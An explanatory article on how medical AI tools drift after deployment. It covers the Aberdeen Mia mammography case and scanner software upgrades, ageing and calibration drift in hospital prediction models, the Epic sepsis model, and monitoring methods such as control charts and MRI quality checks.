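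The researchers gave Kheiron a sample of local cases, and the company proposed a new threshold of 0.2938. The team plotted Mia's monthly recall rate at this threshold and found that it jumped on four of the five machines, on a different date for each. Data in the image files showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to version 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards.

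The staggered dates make it hard to blame anything except the upgrade. A change in the women who attended, for example, would probably have affected all the machines at about the same time. The human readers' performance also changed little. The first reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) rose from 85.4% to 87.9% after the upgrade, and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly not recalled) rose from 95.1% to 95.6%. Although AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* describes research in which the settings used to take a mammogram affected radiologists as well as AI, people looking at the images in Aberdeen had no reason to suspect a problem.

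Kheiron corrected the fault by setting a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. The researchers then compared the results for 45,444 women whose images had not been used to set the thresholds.

| | Women recalled | Cancers caught (of 303) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, original threshold | 48.3% | 298 (98.3%) | 52.1% |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 13.0% | 277 (91.4%) | 87.6% |
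| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 (86.1%) | 95.2% |

Recalibration made Mia usable, but it meant missing 21 cancers that the original threshold would have caught. Mia's recall rate also remained above the UK limit of 9%, although that limit applies to two readers with arbitration, and Kheiron recommends using Mia alongside a human reader. However, Mia would have flagged 47 of 138 women whose cancers human readers missed and who were diagnosed before their next screening.

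Later accounts sometimes merge the two faults. In its guidance *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, the Royal College of Radiologists (2026) describes Mia as already in clinical use and says the upgrade pushed its recall rate to nearly 50%. The 47.7% figure comes from the original threshold and covers all three years. The tripling after the upgrade occurred at the local threshold, where the recall rate peaked at 38.6%. Accounts also disagree about which upgrade was responsible. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, identify it as version 1.10.0.412 and put the increase at about fourfold. A register that recorded exact software versions would settle such questions quickly.

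### How scores move past a fixed threshold

An X-ray detector produces a raw image that is hard for people to read, so the machine's software reduces noise, sharpens edges and adjusts contrast. AI developers mostly train their tools on these processed images, because hospitals rarely keep the raw ones. If an upgrade changes the processing, the same breast produces an image with slightly different pixel values. According to Mackenzie and colleagues, the Aberdeen upgrade changed the sharpness of the images in a way that was hardly visible. Mia, whose weights were fixed, gave the altered images higher scores, so more women scored above the unchanged threshold.

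An illustration with invented numbers shows how small the movement can be. Suppose the scores of women without cancer follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the tool recalls anyone who scores above c = 0.99. If an upgrade adds δ (delta) to every score, the share of these women it recalls is

1 − Φ(c − δ)

where Φ (phi) is the share of the bell curve below a given value. With δ = 0, the tool recalls 16% of them. With δ = 0.94, it recalls 48%. A shift of less than one standard deviation has tripled the recall rate, because a large share of women had scores just below the threshold. With a stricter threshold of 2, the same shift would take the rate from 2.3% to 14.5%, a sixfold increase.

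Suppose that women with cancer score 2.33 higher on average than women without it, with the same spread, which gives a ranking as good as Mia's. The shift raises the tool's sensitivity from 91% to 99%, so a hospital that counted only the cancers caught would conclude that the tool had improved. Checking only the ranking would show no change, because all the scores moved together. The fault is visible in the recall rate and specificity, and moving the threshold up by 0.94 removes it completely.

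With real images, a change may affect some women's scores more than others' and so disturb the ranking, which no new threshold can fully correct. Scores can also fall, which is more dangerous. Both seem to have happened in the Swiss canton of St Gallen, where Blum, Morant and colleagues ran 22,673 mammograms from three models of machine through a commercial tool called ProFound AI (*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, 2026).

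With the same threshold for all three machine models, the tool flagged 23.5% of mammograms from the Siemens machines, 22.7% from the GE machines and 5.0% from the Philips machines. It missed 12 of the 33 cancers that screening found on the Philips machines, compared with 2 of 62 on the Siemens and 2 of 20 on the GE. Setting a separate threshold for each machine model reduced the overall share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7%, but the tool still missed 8 of the 33 cancers found on the Philips machines. Blum and colleagues suspect that the tool was trained on too few Philips images.

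Thirty-three cancers is a small sample, and the researchers chose the thresholds using the same mammograms on which they tested them, which tends to make results look better than they are. They also compared different machines rather than following one machine through an upgrade. Still, a clinic that replaced a Siemens machine with a Philips could see much the same drop. Staff would notice if recalls tripled, because the extra work would soon overwhelm the clinic. If the tool flagged too few women, their workload would fall, and the missed cancers might take years to come to light.

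### A lung tool changed by its own update

In Aberdeen the change came from outside the AI tool, but the Royal College of Radiologists also describes a case in which the tool itself changed. A hospital used software that finds and measures lung nodules, small spots on a chest scan that may be early cancers. After an update, staff noticed that the number and size of the nodules looked different, so they compared results for scans that both versions had analysed. The two versions found different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in size was large enough to change decisions about follow-up.

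The College does not name the product, give the number of scans or cite a publication, so these percentages are weak evidence of how other tools behave. The audit also did not establish which version was right. But the general problem is well known. *Factors influencing the outcome of volumetry tools for pulmonary nodule analysis*, a systematic review, found that measured volumes can differ even between versions of the same software. An Italian position paper, *Low-dose CT for lung cancer screening*, warns that a new release may alter how many patients a clinic recalls and how many nodules it detects. Both report or make the recommendation to keep to one version while following a patient.

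That advice makes sense even if the new version is more accurate. Doctors judge a nodule partly by whether it grows. Suppose the old version measures a nodule at 100 cubic millimetres and the new one measures it at 130. If a patient were scanned before and after the update, the nodule would appear to have grown by 30% even though it had not changed.

A change to an AI tool is easier to investigate than a change to the systems around it. The tool's maker knows about the update, the version number changes, and a hospital that still has access to the old version can run both on the same scans. None of this was true in Aberdeen, where a register of AI tools would have shown the same version of Mia before and after the upgrade. An American hospital that followed CMS's guidance would have retested the X-ray machine, but it would probably have passed, because its images were fine for human readers.

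The obvious check, re-testing Mia on a fixed set of cases with known answers (a reference set), would also have missed the fault. If Aberdeen had run Mia on a reference set of old mammograms after the upgrade, the scores would have been the same as before, since neither the images nor the model's weights had changed. A test for this kind of drift has to use new images from the upgraded machine.

### The case for testing after every change

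Regular tests for hidden failures are useful when nobody knows when a failure will occur, but the date of a software upgrade is known. Scheduled re-evaluation, which means testing a released AI system again at set times, does not take that date into account. With yearly tests, the effects of an upgrade would go unnoticed for six months on average, and for almost a year in the worst case.

The Aberdeen study covered about 18,600 women a year, and the upgrade raised Mia's recall rate by about 20 percentage points. If Mia had been in use and all the machines had been upgraded at once, six months' delay would have led to, roughly estimated, nearly 1,900 unnecessary flags.

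Event-triggered re-evaluation means testing again because something has changed, such as a software version, a scanner or a group of users. Suppose a tool flags 11% of women before an upgrade and 31% after it, roughly the middle of the monthly ranges in Aberdeen. Staff could check the next 100 women, about a week's screening on Aberdeen's busiest machine, and investigate if the tool flags 22 or more. That rule would catch the change about 98% of the time, and would raise a false alarm about once in 900 tests if nothing had changed. It would be much less likely to catch a small shift, so staff would need to check more women to detect one.

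Repairing the fault takes longer than finding it. To set a good threshold, a developer needs images from women with cancer, and routine screening in Aberdeen found only about eight cancers per 1,000 women. Kheiron had so few cancers from after the upgrade that the researchers gave it images from 35 more. Finding 35 cancers normally means screening about 4,400 women. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a study at two English centres, reports that the developer used 10,000 cases from each centre to set a local threshold, as it said it would before any clinical use there. Aberdeen would need more than six months of screening to collect that many cases. A hospital therefore needs a plan for the time between finding a fault and correcting it. The plan may be to switch the tool off and let the readers work as they did before. Hospitals with the same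 machine and software version could also pool their images.

All of this depends on someone knowing a change has happened. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 mammography machines across the UK between January 2023 and February 2024, and found between two and seven software versions in use for each model. Manufacturers usually publish notes on what an upgrade changes, but these are not always complete. One medical physics department tests its machines about every six months, and the researchers say such departments generally do little routine testing of image processing.

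The image files offer a partial solution, because they usually record the version of the software that produced them. A simple program could read that field in every new mammogram and alert someone when it changes. The Aberdeen researchers found the cause of their problem in that field, but only years afterwards. The version number does not capture all the image-processing settings, however. Mackenzie and colleagues found up to five combinations of settings among Hologic machines in the same group of software versions. They also found that some fields were empty, and they know from experience that others can be wrong.

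Some changes happen gradually rather than on a known date. Mackenzie and colleagues list the ageing of the X-ray detector among the things that could alter an image, so wear in a machine could cause drift in an AI tool. The hospital would receive no upgrade notice, so it would have to find the drift through scheduled tests or continuous monitoring of routine inputs, outputs and outcomes.

Another option is to prevent changes. When Mia went into live use in the same screening service in 2023, the hospital paused all changes to the hardware and software of its X-ray machines during the study. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mia helped to find 11 extra cancers among 10,889 women. Human reviewers rechecked the cases of women whom Mia had flagged but the readers had not recalled.

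Even with the pause, Mia's recall rate was 14.6%, compared with 13.0% in the older images. De Vries and colleagues suggest that natural variation or a change in the machines' software before the study began could explain the difference. With this many women, sampling error alone is an unlikely explanation. Mia had also moved from version 2 to version 3, which is another possible cause. Kheiron had recommended recalibrating Mia before the study, but the hospital lacked the time and could not complete the approvals. Hospitals cannot put off upgrades indefinitely, and Mackenzie and colleagues note that some cannot be reversed.

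De Vries and colleagues propose testing AI tools after each change with realistic breast phantoms, artificial objects that staff can X-ray as often as they like. A hospital can compare images of the same phantom from before and after an upgrade without exposing anyone to extra radiation. However, image-processing software may treat a phantom differently from real tissue, so an AI tool could pass the phantom test but fail on real mammograms.

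### Permission for changes planned in advance

Regulators have concentrated on changes made by an AI tool's own maker. In the United States, a maker traditionally had to apply to the FDA again before making a significant change to an approved device, which discouraged updates. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices had reported an update with new data.

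A predetermined change control plan lets a maker get permission for changes in advance. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the planned changes, how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then introduce each change in the plan without a new application.

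For example, the maker of a breast-screening tool could propose to set a new threshold whenever an X-ray manufacturer releases new software. In the plan, the maker would state how many women with and without cancer it will include, and what sensitivity and recall rate the new threshold must achieve. González and colleagues explain that plans can cover compatibility with new machines, retraining, and small extensions such as adding a group of patients. A new purpose or kind of risk still requires a fresh review.

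The FDA published a draft of this guidance in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. The final version added a section on version control, according to RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals. The current text dates from August 2025. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general as a priority for the year to September 2026. Other countries may follow, and RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* describes a document, completed in August 2026, in which an international forum of regulators sets out how agencies could adopt such plans. The European Union's AI Act has a similar arrangement for changes that a maker has planned and documented in advance.

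These plans could make it much faster to correct a tool like Mia, but they do little to help detect the fault. González and colleagues point out that the American and European rules both call for monitoring after release without defining a decline in performance. A maker's test of an update may also leave out a particular hospital's scanners and patients. And a change control plan covers only changes the AI tool's maker makes to its own product, whereas the Aberdeen upgrade was to the X-ray machine, which another company had made.

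## Hospital prediction models that lose accuracy over time

Many hospital prediction models get worse without a single cause or date, unlike the fault in Aberdeen. These models use a patient's records to estimate the chance of an outcome such as kidney injury, admission or death. Patients, treatments and record-keeping all change a little every year, while the model's weights stay the same. Of all the kinds of drift, this one looks most like wear, because the loss of accuracy seems to depend on the model's age.

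### Error plotted against a model's age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) called this "AI aging" in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They defined a model's age as the time since its last training and measured how its error changed with age, much as airline analysts had plotted failures against the age of aircraft parts.

They used 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 US airports, closing prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four outpatient facilities of one hospital, and the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel. To each they applied four standard kinds of model (a form of linear regression, two methods that combine many decision trees, and a neural network), which made 128 pairs of model and dataset. They then simulated 20,000 deployments. For each one they picked a random date t₀, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from dT days later.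 The relative error was

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

where MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. A value of 1 means the model is as good as new, and 2 means its error has doubled. The researchers kept only models that predicted well when new, and only datasets without sudden jumps, because they were most worried about decline that nothing in the data would reveal.

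Performance declined with age in 91% of the pairs. Some errors grew gradually, no faster than linearly. Others stayed low for a year or more and then rose sharply. In a third group, the typical error hardly changed but the gap between good and bad results widened, a problem that would not have been visible in an average. Some errors also rose and fell on a yearly cycle, which is hard to explain as wear because worn parts do not recover on their own. The choice of model also mattered. On one dataset, a neural network failed after a year of accurate predictions, while the linear regression stayed accurate throughout.

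The 91% figure is weaker evidence about medicine than it seems. Only four of the datasets came from a hospital, and those concerned waiting times rather than illness. Eleven were share prices. A random forest (one of the tree methods) predicts by averaging outcomes it has seen, so it cannot forecast a price higher than any in its training data, but this limit does not affect a model that predicts whether a patient will die.

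Vela and colleagues go too far when they argue that ageing is separate from drift in the data because some models declined on data that looked stable. If the mix of cases and outcomes stayed the same, a fixed model's expected error would not change. Their experiment does show that a chart of the outcome can look steady while the data change in ways that make one model less accurate but not another. A later review, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), adopts the word "aging" but attributes the decline to shifts in the data.

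A model left unused for five years would be just as out of date as a copy that ran every day. Its age is only a rough measure of how much the hospital has changed since training, because hospitals do not change at a steady rate.

### Later measurements of ageing

Studies of medical records disagree about how quickly models age. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, studied models that predict suicide attempts, using records from 2005 to 2021 at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. They measured ranking by the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the outcome above one without it (about 0.95 for Mia). A coin toss scores 0.5. They tested an old and a new model on the same year's patients and defined the ageing effect as

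(AUC_new − AUC_old) / (AUC_new − 0.5)

averaged over the available years. Models trained on a single year's patients lost more than 17% of their advantage over chance after eight years. If a new model scored 0.80, the old one would score about 0.75. Xiong and colleagues' own method, which hedges against plausible future changes when it sets the weights, lost less than 8%.

However, their measure compares old models with new ones, so an old model can appear to age because new models have improved. An old model that stays at 0.80 while new ones reach 0.85 has "aged" by 14% without getting any worse. Something similar may have happened in Boston, where single-year models averaged 0.763 on patients from their own year but 0.829 on patients from 2020. Part of the measured ageing is therefore probably improvement that the old models missed, which is still a reason to retrain them but a weaker reason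 for alarm.

Intensive care models in Hong Kong lost less accuracy as they aged. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* compares models trained on each year's data from 2008 to 2017, all tested on patients from 2018. The 2008 model scored 0.852 and the 2017 model scored 0.878. The 2013 model scored highest, at 0.881.

### Three kinds of change

Here, x stands for what the hospital records about a patient and y for the outcome. The data can change in three ways, which need different repairs.

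The inputs, P(x), can change while the risk for any given patient, P(y|x), stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied an emergency department near Perth, Australia, where the average patient was 1.7 years older in 2023 than in 2018. If a 75-year-old with chest pain is as likely to need a bed as before, a model that predicted her risk accurately still does, and the department sees more people like her. But the model may become less accurate overall if its training data included few such patients and it learned little about them.

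The frequency of the outcome, P(y), can change while patients with the outcome still look the same, so that P(x|y) is constant. In the influenza season more patients have influenza, though the illness looks as it did in summer. A cough and fever now mean influenza more often. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds move by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × (new overall odds / old overall odds)

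The relation between inputs and outcome, P(y|x), can also change, which is usually called concept drift. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure. Two patients with identical records, one from before the change and one from after, face different risks.

These categories overlap. P(y) is the sum of P(y|x)P(x) over all kinds of patient, so the outcome can become rarer only if the mix of patients or their risks have changed. The case where all the odds change by the same factor still deserves its own category because it is by far the easiest to repair.

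### Good ranking, wrong risks

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens. Among patients to whom it gives a risk r, a share r should have the outcome:

P(y = 1 | predicted risk = r) = r

A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, much as Mia ranked women well but had the wrong threshold for Aberdeen. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule to offer a biopsy when the risk of aggressive prostate cancer reaches 10%. Under that rule, a model that overestimates risk will send many men for biopsies they do not need.

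The best-known long-run evidence comes from US veterans' hospitals. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models on admissions from 2003 to predict which patients would suffer sudden kidney damage in hospital, then tested them on each of the next nine years. All seven continued to rank patients by risk about equally well, with an AUC of about 0.75, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. The overestimate grew over time for the regression models and stayed small for the random forest and the neural network.

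Kidney injuries fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions over the period, which could harm calibration without changing how a model ranks patients. If nothing else had changed, then by Bayes' rule every patient's odds of injury would have been multiplied by 0.79, so a patient with a predicted risk of 20% would have had a true risk of 16.5%. But patients also became older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer. Davis and colleagues link the differences between models to changes in how the predictors related to the outcome.

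EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, drifted much further. Van Calster and colleagues report figures from 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted deaths in 5.6% of cases and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6% and only 2.8% died. Surgery had improved, and surgeons may have begun operating on patients they would once have turned away. The AUC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. An average hospital that compared its deaths with the model's predictions in 2011 would have wrongly concluded that its results were excellent.

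Newer studies mostly confirm the pattern. Williams and colleagues trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on 455,496 later visits. Its average AUC was slightly higher than in training (0.875 against 0.860). But its forecast of the beds needed each day was off by an average of 7.4 beds, compared with almost none in training. The worst quarter was in early 2022, when Western Australia had its first major wave of COVID-19.

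Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time. The table compares results before deployment with those from the seventh month onwards. The calibration slope should be 1, and a slope below 1 means high predictions are too high and low ones too low.

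| What the system predicts | AUC before deployment | AUC later | Slope before | Slope later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Complications, from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

In the first two systems, the calibration slope fell within six months, when the AUC had barely changed. The scan-based system was an exception, because its ranking declined as much as its calibration. The declines were associated more with missing and late data than with changes in the patients. These associations come from four anonymous systems and one author, but they suggest a practical advantage to tracking missing data, since a hospital can count missing inputs immediately but may wait weeks to learn the outcomes.

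A model's calibration can shift without making the model less useful for clinical decisions, as *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports for models that predict delirium and sepsis. For example, if doctors act when the predicted risk is 20% or higher, a shift from 60% to 50% does not change their decision.

### The Epic sepsis model: one fault from the start, another from COVID-19

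Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment helps. Epic Systems makes the record software in many American hospitals and included a model that alerts staff when a patient's sepsis score is high. Kopanitsa cites the model as a widely used system that did poorly in outside evaluations.

*External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) is the best known of these studies. The researchers tested a model developed by Epic on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently,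 which probably explains part of the gap in AUC.

These findings are not evidence of drift, because the researchers did not show that the model had once worked well in Michigan and then declined. The simplest reading is that it never worked well there, which an acceptance test could have revealed. A hospital can run such a model silently on past patients and leave it off if it fails.

A second study by Wong's group counted sepsis alerts at 24 US hospitals as the first COVID-19 patients arrived in 2020. The number of daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals held 35% fewer patients, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Some of the rise in the share occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and so had fewer healthier patients, but this cannot explain the rise in the total number of alerts. COVID-19 causes fever and fast breathing, as sepsis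 does, so both the model's inputs and their meaning had changed. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020.

Even a thorough acceptance test in 2019 could not have predicted this, and a yearly re-test due in November would not have been much use. Simply counting the alerts each day would have shown the jump within days.

Epic overhauled the model in 2022, the news outlet STAT reported that October. It changed the model's inputs and its definition of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Local training should help with the first fault. It also means two hospitals with the same product may have models with different weights, so each hospital's version would need its own register entry, acceptance test and baseline.

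### Recalibrating, retraining and withdrawing

The cheapest repair is to leave the model alone and correct its output. Recalibration commonly uses the formula

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

where logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. A statistician chooses a and b to fit recent patients whose outcomes are known. Changing a moves everybody's odds by the same factor, and changing b spreads the risks out or pulls them together. If the fall in kidney injuries had been the only change in the veterans' hospitals, a = −0.23 and b = 1 would have corrected it.

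Recalibration of this kind, like a new threshold, cannot repair ranking. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive care in Silesia from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes "level drift", which a new baseline risk can fix, from "structural drift", which needs a new model. Many risk factors changed in importance between the earlier and later years, but the changes partly cancelled out, so the model as a whole showed only level drift. A hospital that rebuilt its model as soon as one risk factor weakened might therefore do a lot of unnecessary work.

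Retraining sets new weights from newer data. In the Perth simulation, it cut the average daily error from 7.4 beds to between 4 and 4.5. Retraining every three months was no better than retraining every six. The error still rose slowly, perhaps because each round used all the old data, which diluted the recent changes. Using only recent data carries a different risk. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* warns that a full refit on a small new dataset can fit chance variation instead of lasting patterns. Feng and colleagues add that any update may make a model worse. A retrained model therefore needs a new test before use, as a repaired pump does.

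Feng and colleagues also want hospitals to be able to suspend a model when its performance drops badly. Suspension is the obvious choice when a fault is serious and nobody yet understands it, as with the sepsis alerts in April 2020, but it is only safe if staff can still do the job without the model.

It is hard to predict when a model will need recalibration. *Emerging algorithmic bias* follows three models of deaths, readmissions and pneumonia after surgery from 2014 to 2023, using a procedure that recalibrated a model whenever monitoring showed that its performance had declined. The model of deaths needed recalibration twice, in 2014 and 2018. The pneumonia model needed it four times and the readmission model six, including twice each in 2020. A yearly schedule would have meant 30 recalibrations instead of 12, and would still have been too slow in 2020. Davis and colleagues had reached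 the same view from the kidney data and advised hospitals to respond to periods of rapid drift as well as following a schedule. Two of the three models recovered their calibration but not their accuracy.

### How a working alert spoils its own test

A technician can measure a pump's flow without changing it, but doctors who act on a prediction can prevent the predicted event.

Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of dangerously low blood pressure. Staff see the alerts and treat all 100, which halves the risk, so 20 patients have an episode. In the records, the model seems to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two, although it was right about what would have happened without treatment. If a statistician recalibrates the model to predict 20% for such patients, and the alert threshold is 30%, the alerts stop. Staff no longer treat these patients early, and 40 of the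 next 100 have an episode.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the better an alert works, the faster it will appear to deteriorate. This complicates some of the evidence for ageing. In Kopanitsa's study, two of the systems with falling slopes warned ward staff about patient deterioration and sepsis. Successful treatment of high-risk patients would also lower the slopes soon after deployment, which is when they began to fall. The data on missing inputs suggest that treatment does not explain all of the fall, but the study cannot separate its effect from that of ageing. The models in the veterans' hospitals and in Perth ran on past records and did not influence care, so this effect cannot explain their drift.

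The cleanest solution is to hide the predictions for a random selection of patients and compare those patients with the rest, but this is ethically difficult for a sepsis alert that doctors believe in. Researchers can also use statistical methods to try to estimate what would have happened without treatment, but these methods depend on strong assumptions that would have to hold for as long as the monitoring lasts. Feng and colleagues do not think anyone has a definitive answer.

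### A hospital unit for watching models

Hospitals already have quality improvement teams, and Feng and colleagues propose similar "AI-QI" units for AI. In these units, clinicians, statisticians, IT staff and model developers would monitor each model continuously, tell its users how it is performing, and arrange repairs. Some of the work would be routine, such as joining the hospital's mailing lists to learn about new treatment policies before they affect a model.

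Their main statistical tool is the control chart, which comes from factories. One kind, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, adds up small errors that all point the same way:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + d_t − k)

Here d_t is the latest error, such as the predicted risk minus what happened, and k is an allowance for chance. Random errors tend to cancel out, while errors that persist in one direction add up until S passes a limit and triggers an alarm. In a simulation of a blood-pressure model, Feng and colleagues changed the relation between inputs and outcome at the thirtieth patient, and the chart raised the alarm at the thirty-fifth.

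Real drift is usually slower and harder to see. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that testing a model requires at least 100 to 200 patients with the rarer outcome. With kidney injury in 6.2% of admissions, that means roughly 1,600 to 3,200 admissions. Outcomes can also take weeks or months to become known. Feng and colleagues suggest tracking an earlier outcome instead, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival.

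The hospital and the vendor would probably share the work of re-testing. A vendor can pool data from many hospitals, but it would be checking its own product. A hospital doesn't have that conflict of interest, but it has far less data. In HealthExec's *FDA commissioner urges health systems to strengthen AI quality oversight* (2024), Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said that no US health system could continuously validate its AI.

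### What monitoring was like at Mayo Clinic

*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, by Faust, Wilson and colleagues, describes two years of monitoring Control Tower, a model at Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Control Tower estimates which inpatients need palliative care (relief of symptoms in serious illness). It uses 126 inputs and runs about 80,000 times a day.

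Four members of the development team took turns monitoring the model, each for a month at a time. The person on duty checked a set of charts every Monday and Thursday, which took five to ten minutes if nothing was wrong. The charts compared the model's inputs and predicted risks from the last two weeks with the training data, and showed how often the model had run.

Most of the faults in the team's log were in the supporting IT infrastructure. A database became unavailable during its nightly update, somebody rebooted a server without telling the team, and an upgrade to the hospital's record system caused errors. During the pandemic, when the hospital had put IT staff on leave, repairs that normally took a day could take a week.

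The hospital adopted a new laboratory code for blood tests for troponin, a sign of heart damage, but the model was not set up to read it. The tests therefore seemed to become rarer, as if the patients had changed. The team fixed the problem by linking the new code to the old input. Automatic retraining might have trained the model to rely on the missing tests, so Faust and colleagues advise looking for faults like this before retraining anything.

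The team never monitored whether the predictions were right. That required a separate system to collect data on which patients received palliative care, and other work took priority. The team could see that inputs or predicted risks had changed, but could not measure calibration or ranking. If a well-staffed team at a famous hospital ran out of time to check one model's predictions, a smaller hospital with 20 models is unlikely to manage it without help.

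The team also found it hard to agree on how large a shift mattered. One person might dismiss a 5% shift in an input that another would want to fix at once, so they discussed such cases by email. Over the two years, the average predicted risk rose by 0.005% a day, which Faust and colleagues considered too small to matter in practice. If that means percentage points, the total rise was nearly four points, in a model that predicts a risk close to zero for most patients. Without the outcomes, nobody could tell whether the patients had become sicker or the model had drifted.

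## Routine quality checks on AI-built MRI images at the Royal Marsden

The Mayo Clinic team could not check its model's predictions because it had no data on what happened to the patients, but a hospital that uses AI to build images can get a comparison within minutes by scanning the same patient again without the AI. The Royal Marsden, a cancer hospital in London, has tried this with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). In *Quantitative image quality metrics enable resource-efficient quality control*, White, Shur and colleagues (2025) tested the AI much as hospitals test the scanner itself, with an acceptance test, a baseline and then constancy tests.

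### Two scans of the same patient

An MRI scanner records radio signals, which software turns into an image in a step called reconstruction. Scans are slow because a sharp image normally needs many measurements. The Royal Marsden's Siemens scanners can take fewer measurements and use an AI tool, Deep Resolve, to remove noise and sharpen the result. For one type of rectal image, the standard scan took at least four minutes and the AI-assisted scan took at most 2 minutes 37 seconds.

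If an update changed the AI, staff might not notice. *Reproducibility and quality assurance in MRI*, a journal editorial, warns that faults in AI-built images are increasingly hard for people to see, and that a manufacturer's routine checks may be ineffective after a major software update. Radiologists could score the images regularly, but this takes a lot of their time and their judgements vary, so White and colleagues wanted a measurement that a computer could make.

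The researchers recruited 58 patients between April 2023 and August 2024 and used four scanners, two at 1.5 tesla and two at 3 tesla. Each patient had an AI scan and a standard scan, one straight after the other and in the same position. Images from the first 50 patients provided the baseline, and radiologists had scored them as the acceptance test. Scans of the last eight patients served as constancy tests.

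For each patient, the researchers calculated 14 metrics on the central part of the images. Eleven were paired metrics, which compare the AI image with the standard one. The other three were unpaired. They describe a single image, such as how sharp its edges are, so they need no second scan.

A common paired metric is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

pSNR = 10 × log₁₀(max² / MSE)

Here max is the brightest pixel value in the standard image, and MSE is the average squared difference between matching pixels in the two images. If the brightest pixel is 1,000 and the typical difference is 20, the MSE is 400 and the ratio is 34 decibels. If the typical difference doubles to 40, the ratio falls to 28 decibels. Despite its name, the ratio measures how much the two images differ, so it can fall when the AI removes noise that is present in the standard image, even though the AI image is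 cleaner.

### The control chart and its four rules

White and colleagues used a simpler control chart than the CUSUM. It plots each new result against the average and standard deviation of the baseline, and four rules set when to investigate. The last column of the table gives the chance of meeting each condition when nothing has changed, assuming results are independent and normally distributed.

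| Rule | Condition | Chance if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One result more than 2 standard deviations from the average | 4.6% |
| 2 | One result more than 3 standard deviations away | 0.3% |
| 3 | Two results in a row more than 2 standard deviations away | 0.2% |
| 4 | Four results in a row more than 1 standard deviation away | 1.0% |

Rule 1 is only a warning. When a result breaks it, staff check the other three rules in order and inspect the data if the result breaks any of them. Suppose the baseline average is 34 decibels with a standard deviation of 1, and this month's result is 31.7. That breaks Rule 1 but not Rule 2, whose limit is 31. If last month's result was 31.9, this month's also breaks Rule 3. If the previous three results were instead 32.6, 32.8 and 32.5, this month's breaks Rule 4 but not Rule 3.

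The figure for Rule 4 comes from multiplying probabilities. A normal result is more than 1 standard deviation from the average 31.7% of the time, so the chance of four in a row is 0.317⁴, or about 1%. Medical laboratories use a similar set of rules, which Westgard explains in *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules*. His version counts a run only if all the results fall on the same side of the average, which cuts the chance of four in a row to about 0.13%. White and colleagues do not specify a side. The stricter version seems better for finding drift, since a lasting change should push results in one direction.

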